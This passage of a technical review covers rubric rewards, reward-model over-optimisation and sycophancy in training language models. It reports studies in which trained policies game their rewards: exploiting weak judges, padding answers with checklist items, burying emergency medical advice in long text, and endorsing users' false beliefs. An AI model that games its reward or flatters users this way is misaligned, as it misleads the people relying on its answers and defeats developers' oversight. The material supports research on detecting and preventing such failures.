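| AI judge's score, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did as well as the human ones when the model was given a reference answer, though the gap of 1.1 points is too small to show that they were better. Without references, the score fell by about four points. Using GPT-4o, a stronger model, recovered part of that loss, bringing the score without references to 34.2%. So people can write reference answers instead of criteria, but the method still depends on their knowledge. General criteria applied to every prompt, such as "the response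 is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubrics. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2%. They suspect models write weak pitfall criteria because predicting the most important mistakes takes human intuition and expertise.

HealthBench adds up criteria, so it can reward a policy for covering many points even if its answers get worse in other ways. Later studies looked for this kind of decline.

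### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A policy can gain reward without improving if the judge gives credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often this happens. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' verdicts.

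The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge newly credited the policy with meeting, and counted a credit as false if all three checkers rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of false credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

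HealthBench scores confirmed that the weak judge harmed training. The policy trained with it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Gunjal and colleagues had trained with the same weak judge, so a better one might have improved their results.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as with the steps to 780 mEq. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right subject but didn't make the required point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help with any judge, though it won't remove most of the errors.

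In ordinary training, nobody knows a judge's biases in advance, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus of 0.5 for answers containing self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to exploit a bias sooner when good answers already had the rewarded feature, because training reinforced quality and the feature together. On HealthBench, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

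A stronger judge is the natural remedy, but a judge used for training has to read every answer the policy writes. In one later study, the strong judge cost twenty times as much per token as the weak one, so the researchers could afford it only for periodic checks.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge and takes less compute. They show the policy the rubric, have it write an answer, and compare how likely it is to write that answer with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the three checkers' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

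### When the rubric leaves things out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to answers from the same model before reinforcement learning. Their three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

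On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's completeness rose by 1.07 points, but its conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives examples of the criteria. One requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Another requires it to advise consulting a healthcare provider, which a policy can satisfy by adding the same sentence to every answer.

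*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the weighted sum itself is also to blame. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, which raised its coverage, meaning its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, from 26.6 to 32.1. But training also lowered the model's appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, as measured by separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

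In one case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text. In another case, the advice to call the emergency services came only after more than 2,000 characters.

A weighted sum adds reward for each criterion separately. Getting the emergency decision right may take reasoning that a small model can't do reliably, but any model can add a reminder to drink water. If both criteria have the same weight, the policy can increase its reward more easily by adding reminders.

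The researchers confirmed this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they just reworded an answer. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping the key advice and mentioning one more checklist item.

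### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests several fixes on the same medical task. Its own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's reward whatever else the answer contains.

In the bicarbonate example, one group could contain the criteria about the safe dose, with a total weight of 2.6, and another the criteria about the calculation and the patient's data, with a total weight of 2.7. The dangerous answer would then get 0 instead of 0.38, because it fails all three criteria in the first group and one in the second. The safe answer would still get 0.49. If a careless judge passed the dangerous answer on every criterion in the second group, it would get 0.51 again, unless that group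 had a failure clause for recommending the full dose at once.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers about 40% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

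Shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning much. Grouping the criteria or giving one score for the whole rubric helped, even with the criteria unchanged. In medicine, ProRubric did no better than the single score that Gunjal and colleagues had tried. On scientific questions, the methods that kept the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

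None of these rewards restored the medical policy's appropriateness to its level before training. They still add up scores across groups, so extra material still raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Changing how the scores are summed recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points lost. Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing criteria, which may explain much of the rest.

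Imitation was a surprisingly good alternative. Fine-tuning on the sample answers that came with the rubric data raised the untrained model's appropriateness score to 66.3 and slightly beat ProRubric on HealthBench coverage. But it lowered scores on difficult science questions, by 12 points for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The damage also depended on the task. For creative and other writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even with a weighted sum, and two AI judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing was different. In science, one of these judges preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and the other in about 90%, so the choice of judge could reverse the conclusion about which model was better.

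### Hiding criteria and attacking the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but randomly ignores some of its criteria, usually 30% to 50%, at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer to a prompt, so the rewards stay comparable. A policy that opens each answer with a tidy list to satisfy "well organised" gets no reward for the list when that criterion is dropped.

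They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with a cheap judge and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger one. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model:

| Share of criteria ignored | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late in training | Science, best score | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
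| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best scores but slowed the decline that followed, so it is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. In medicine, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did even worse, with a late score of 27.0 in medicine. The researchers suggest that the added weight put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

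Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If a rubric contains "well organised" and "clearly structured", and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the pair 50% of the time. In the experiments, dropping them together further improved the stronger judge's scores in both fields and at every model size.

In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair a rubric before training starts. One AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another agent then revises the rubric to catch the defect, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until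 the repair adds a check on the location.

The rubric for the letter to the brother has the same kind of gap. An answer could say no clearly, avoid blame, offer another kind of help and still invent a job loss. If an attack produced this letter, the developer would see that the rubric needs a criterion about sticking to what the user said.

Across nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the same language model both attacks and repairs the rubrics, so it can find only the defects it can anticipate and recognise.

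Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, address the problem that a total score can rise while some of its parts fall. They compare answers on each quality separately, so that a large gain in completeness can't hide a loss in accuracy. They also bring back ordinary comparisons, using overall preferences to find qualities that the rubric doesn't mention.

### The work that remains for people

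Even the most automated of these methods use human work. *Constitutional AI* removed people from harmlessness labelling but still used human preferences about helpfulness, and crowd workers compared the finished models. People also had to choose the principles, and someone has to decide which takes priority when two conflict.

In medicine and other specialist fields, experts are most useful where models write the weakest criteria. They can supply reference answers, which added about four points in work by Gunjal and colleagues. They can also name dangerous mistakes and identify the decisions an answer must get right, however detailed the rest of it is. Writing a rubric takes longer than choosing between two answers, but an AI judge can apply it to every answer the policy writes to that prompt, while a human comparison covers only two.

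People also have to check the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three checkers with medical and scientific experts and found that the checkers agreed with the experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. A developer can make the same comparison on a few hundred answers and repeat it during training, because a judge that was reliable on early answers may miss the faults of later ones.

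People may still have to compare answers themselves for short stories or personal letters, where criteria can't choose between two good answers. For medical advice, physicians can write additional criteria that the developer keeps out of training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, such criteria showed that appropriateness was falling while the usual score rose. Once a developer adds these criteria to the reward, they no longer work as a test, and experts have to write new ones.

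## Stopping in time and collecting fresh judgements

A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared, and training moves the policy away from those answers. Suppose raters compared three- to ten-sentence letters to the brother, and the longer ones usually won because they gave a reason and offered some other kind of help. The reward model may learn that longer letters are better. That works up to ten sentences, but raters compared no forty-sentence letters, so the model hasn't learned that those are worse, and scores keep rising as the policy writes longer letters.

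Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish this problem from ordinary noise in the scores. Noise makes the reward rise faster than quality, because some of the answers chosen for their high scores scored well by luck. If the variance of true quality is three times that of the noise, each extra point of reward comes with about three-quarters of a point of quality. Under simple assumptions about the noise, quality still rises. It falls when the policy reaches answers for which a higher score no longer goes with better writing. Over-optimisation is training past that point, so that the proxy reward (the reward used in training) keeps rising while quality declines.

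### How quality rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues measured this with human raters in 2020. They trained several policies against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked the raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences.

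Measuring a curve like this with people would take many comparisons at every point, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the answers with the gold model.

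Two formulas fitted the gold scores, with *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. Roughly, *a* sets how fast quality rises at first and *b* how soon the gains wear off. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, reinforcement learning gives:

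| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0 |

The peak is at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) ≈ 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. By a KL divergence of 148, the whole gain is gone. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to *d*, so it would nearly triple between those two points.

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so quality peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data helped, but going over the same data four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from training, though its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on up to 1,000 answers per prompt and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

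Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the preference data is complete. Yang and colleagues also saw over-optimisation with rubric rewards in their rubric dropout experiments.

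The curve isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every answer's true score. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Errors cause a decline when they raise the scores of the answers that training favours.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified case where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, their limit is roughly:

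greatest gain ≈ σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln *M*)

Here σ is the spread in quality among the starting model's answers, *K* is the KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold for *K* by only ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 11%.

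Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score across their tests. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but both curves imply steeply diminishing returns from more labels. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and have not yet tested the rule on a policy in training or with human preferences.

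### Signs in a training run

The clearest sign that training should stop is a reward that rises while people's preference for the answers falls. A developer can see this only by having people judge the answers during training. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and halving that margin takes about 400 comparisons. A small check can therefore detect a sharp drop in preference but not the start of a slow decline.

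Growing length is cheaper to track. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions that have known answers, which makes the decline easy to measure:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% | 0.0009 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% | 0.0020 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% | 0.0073 |

The accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, but a larger test after training showed even worse results. Of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 right that it had got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence was tiny at every step in the table, so a KL limit borrowed from another project might never have stopped the run.

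Repeated phrases are a third sign. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Bai and colleagues' early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing or redirecting was an easy way to score well on harmlessness, while helpfulness took longer to learn. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

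The policy can also lose variety. If twenty letters to the brother all open with the same sentence, the policy has probably settled on an opening that the reward model scores highly. This also limits the next round of labels, because raters can compare only what the policy produces. To reduce the problem, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

Some failures are obvious to anyone who reads the answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes a run in which quality dropped sharply around step 700 because the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

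Developers can also get a warning of overoptimization without collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training began to give higher scores than the other. This method misses any error that both models learned, and such shared errors are likely when the same raters supplied both halves.

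### Train, check, stop, relabel

A developer who sees these signs can stop, but stopping only preserves what the policy has gained so far. To improve it further, the developer has to go round the RLHF loop again, this time with regular checks by people:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for a limited number of steps, saving copies along the way.
2. Have people compare a sample of its answers with those of the previous saved copy.
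3. Continue while people prefer the newer answers. If they start to prefer the older ones, stop and go back to the better copy.
4. Collect comparisons of that copy's answers, refit the reward model on the old and new comparisons together, and start again.

In an early example of collecting fresh judgements, Bai and colleagues retrained weekly. They suspected that their reward model was unreliable at high scores because it had seen few excellent answers, and the latest policy was the best source of those. To test whether fresh answers helped, rather than just extra data, they compared two training runs that each used about 44,000 comparisons. One used only answers from early models. The other used equal parts of those, answers picked by best-of-N sampling, and answers from policies trained in the weekly loop. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

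Later rounds are harder to label. The final reward model matched people's choices on 74% of comparisons of the early models' answers but only 67% of comparisons from the loop, perhaps because those answers were all fairly good. Meta also collected new preferences for Llama 2 about once a week, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes, and kept 1.5 million older public comparisons in the data throughout.

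Under the formula for reinforcement learning, covering the same distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a refitted reward model each time, would raise the gold score by an estimated *b* × *d* × ln *k*. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the peak of 1.79 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues assumed that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that distances add up.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gains mostly flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. But in the first round the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, while in the fourth it stayed positive.

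Refitting the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round's or a fixed-size sample, partly because it used more data. It was safest to start each new round from the original supervised model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, which had already over-optimised, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, which is a good reason to save copies often.

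How often to refit is a separate decision. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues compared several schedules with a 9-billion-parameter policy (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). One schedule used only choices collected on the starting model's answers. Another started afresh with a new reward model after every 25,600 choices, and a third updated the reward model and the policy after every 64.

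The best version also selected which pairs of answers to have judged. The policy generated sixteen answers to each prompt, and 100 small reward predictors estimated which answer in each pair would be preferred. The system then requested a judgement on the pair with the most disagreement among the predictors. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it would request a comparison of "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since a choice between two equivalent answers gives no useful information.

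This version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the results of 200,000 choices on the starting model's answers. The researchers also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but the projection extends the curves well beyond their data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices and judged the final answers. With human raters, updating after every 64 choices would require people to be available throughout the run.

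Frequent updates alone didn't prevent collapse. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, without having to slow learning down.

### Written feedback from a stand-in expert

These studies mostly use choices between two answers. Ye and Benton wanted to know how far a small amount of expert criticism could go on tasks where experts can judge an answer well but don't have time to judge many. They used a stronger Claude model in place of the human expert:

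| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a suggested topic | Write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on an AI safety proposal |
| Policy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Prompts for training and testing | 500 and 150 | About 300 and 60 |
| Gain from training on the expert's own scores | 39 points | 18 points |

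The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer and then a score from 0 to 100. Training directly on its scores took on the order of 100,000 of them, far more than human experts could supply. Ye and Benton measured how much of the resulting gain they could recover with methods that needed fewer of the expert's scores. Even the runs trained directly on those scores eventually collapsed into repetitive answers, so the researchers stopped them manually.

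For the cheaper methods, the grader was the same kind of model as the policy. With only the expert's instructions, it recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on research plans. These were the best results before over-optimisation, and the researchers found them by having the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps.

In the first method, the researchers improved the grader's prompt. The expert model read ten answers, along with its own critiques and the grader's, and wrote a rubric to bring the grader's judgement closer to its own. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics, kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's, and averaged those scores. Every 50 training steps, they had the expert score about 100 new answers. If the expert's score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, they stopped training, collected new critiques and generated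 new rubrics.

In the second method, they fine-tuned graders to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores. They collected new critiques of the current policy's answers at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, because these graders were harder to exploit and needed less monitoring.

| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader, stopped in time | 8% of the gap | 39% |
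| New prompts for the grader | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

New prompts clearly helped for stories, but for research plans they did no better than the original grader. In both tasks, nearly all the benefit came from the first rewrite. The method used most of its expert samples to check the policy and choose between prompts, and very few to write them. Choosing the examples on which the grader was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, made no difference. This differs from the result of Asghari and colleagues, whose predictors learned from thousands of chosen pairs rather than ten examples in a prompt.

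Fine-tuning needed a large first batch of critiques. With only a few, it made the story grader agree with the expert less than before. The smallest settings that worked used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more in each round.

Another test showed the value of judging current answers. Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch with the story grader from each of three successive rounds. The second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the starting model's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on early answers, so a test on those answers wouldn't have revealed the difference. The later graders had also been given more critiques, which may explain part of the difference.

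### Why the critiques mattered

Ye and Benton also trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as in their largest setting. Each refit restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised within 200 steps every time. With the critiques alone, the grader did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores with the same amount of data, recovering about 80% of the gap.

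A grader trained only on scores could learn to predict them from length or vocabulary, which a policy can easily change, while one that learns to write critiques has to look for actual faults in new stories. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the score-only grader also gave a number immediately, while the others reasoned first.

Reasoning alone probably isn't enough. In the short-story study by Raychev and colleagues, the reasoning judges had no expert critiques to learn from, and they were usually worse to train against than judges that answered immediately.

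Ye and Benton also tried to predict over-optimisation from the agreement between grader and expert. Graders that agreed more with the expert were usually better to train against, but the expert's score sometimes fell even while agreement was positive. An estimate based on the two sets of scores mostly predicted improvement, even when quality was falling. The best time to stop also varied between runs with the same data, so a developer can't find it in one run and reuse it in others.

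### What the stand-in leaves unproved

The experiments show that one language model can learn another's judgement from written feedback. People may be harder to learn from. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points, but it always followed the same instructions and wrote at length. Human experts differ in taste, and many would write two sentences where the model wrote a page. A model may also be able to imitate another model's prose more easily than a person's, especially when both models come from the same company, as they did in the research task.

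Collecting the labels would still take a lot of time. The smallest setting for research plans needs 4,500 critiques by the end of the first refit. At half an hour each, they would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

Opus 4.1, the expert model that supplied the feedback, also gave the final scores. If it overrates a certain kind of ending, the policy will learn to write that ending and its final score will rise. The study therefore can't show that readers would prefer the stories or that researchers would choose the plans. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. A direct test would have people write the critiques for one group of runs and different people judge the results.

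### Penalties, length corrections and ensembles

Other defences, such as the KL penalty, try to delay over-optimisation without new judgements. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping early. It didn't raise the peak gold score, and a developer still has to choose β without knowing where the peak is. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Bai and colleagues used a β of only 0.001. Since their KL divergence was usually below 100, the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

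Length corrections target one known bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. Correcting for length is therefore reasonable, and it also makes evaluation fairer. It lowered their policies' win rates against human-written summaries by about 5 points, leaving the largest policy's at about 65%. But a policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing more can still do so in other ways, such as apologising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

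An ensemble uses several reward models, on the assumption that they will disagree about unfamiliar answers. Suppose three models score an unfamiliar letter 2.6, 2.3 and −0.4, and an ordinary one 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. The unfamiliar letter has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.3, but a developer who uses the lowest score would give the ordinary letter the higher reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that cautious rules like this reduce overoptimization, even when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

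Wolf and colleagues got weaker results by combining the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging their scores worked no better than using the latest model alone. Taking the lowest score helped more when the reward models were larger, and by the fourth round it worked almost as well as refitting on all the data. Running several full models also multiplies the computation needed for scoring. Asghari and colleagues limited the extra computation by attaching their 100 predictors to one shared model, which added less than 5% to its size.

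An ensemble can only flag errors on which its members disagree. If most raters overlooked the invented job loss, every reward model trained on their choices may give that letter a high score.

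## When people approve of the wrong answer

Fresh judgements can correct a reward model that predicts people's preferences inaccurately, but they don't help when raters approve of a wrong answer. A reward model that predicts those raters perfectly will score the wrong answer highly too.

Suppose the user who wants to refuse the loan once guaranteed their brother's bank loan, and writes that refusing him now will end their responsibility for that debt. It won't, because the guarantee still covers it. One answer includes the letter and congratulations on being free of the debt. Another includes the same letter and a warning that the bank can still ask the user to pay. A rater who knows little about guarantees may prefer the first answer, which is warmer and contains no bad news. Training on that choice rewards sycophancy. An answer can also mislead raters without agreeing with anyone, for example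 by citing a bank rule that doesn't exist.

### Do people prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such a preference in 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, but no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Being truthful also helped an answer win.

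The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, because a reward model had picked each from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored them above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

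Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's belief, so persuasive writing probably explains their mistakes better than flattery does. Sharma and colleagues had also blocked their internet access.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) weakens the idea that people generally reward flattery. The researchers point out that a good answer should agree with a user who is right. They used an AI judge to decide whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The judge matched human verdicts about 92% and 93% of the time on two test sets.

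| Data set | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest when agreement was appropriate, such as when users made correct factual claims. The data sets differed most when users were wrong about moral or personal matters. In those cases, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in the comparisons by Bai and colleagues, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured answers that pushed back.

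These differences suggest that the strength of the preference depends on who judges and what the developer asks them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the three data sets, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce. They also warn that people might reward agreement because the user is right, and the reward model might still learn the cruder rule that agreement is good.

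### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on such a reward makes a policy more sycophantic. They analyze prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and assign each answer an endorsement value of 1 if it supports the belief and 0 if it corrects it.

Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, e^(reward/β), and divides by Z. (With the paper's inverse β, the weight is e^(β × reward).) The share of endorsing answers then changes by:

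change in share = covariance(endorsement, e^(reward/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if endorsing answers have higher weights on average than correcting ones, and sycophancy rises exactly when that is so. If *p* is the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the belief, the same change is:

change in share = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average weight of endorsing answers − average weight of correcting answers) / Z

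Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers endorse the user's mistaken belief that the guarantee has ended, and the other 80% correct it. Endorsing answers get a reward of 1, and corrections get 0. With β = 1, an endorsing answer has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72 and a correction has a weight of 1, so Z = 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 1.34. The share of endorsing answers rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72/1.34 ≈ 0.20, to about 40%. With β = 0.5, an endorsing answer has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39, and the share rises to about 65%.

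| β | Share after training, from 20% | Share after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

A model that almost never endorses the belief before training changes little unless β is very small. The last row describes the best possible policy, and real training usually stops well before reaching it.

When β is large, the weight is close to 1 + reward/β, and the condition becomes a comparison of two averages:

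change in share ≈ *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting) / β

With β = 10 in the example, this gives 0.16 × 1/10, or 1.6 percentage points. Sycophancy therefore rises under light training whenever endorsing answers receive a higher reward on average.

With stronger training, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose one correction in ten explains the guarantee so clearly that it earns 5, while the other nine earn 0 and every endorsing answer still earns 1. Corrections then average 0.5. At β = 10 the endorsing share rises from 20% to 20.6%, but at β = 1 it falls to 4%, because training heavily favours the corrections that earn 5.

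### From raters' choices to the reward

The gap in average reward between endorsing and correcting answers comes from comparisons between the two. Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias as the average log-odds that people choose the endorsing answer in these comparisons. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the gap in reward. If they don't, the bias guarantees a gap in the same direction only if it exceeds an allowance for the model's errors.

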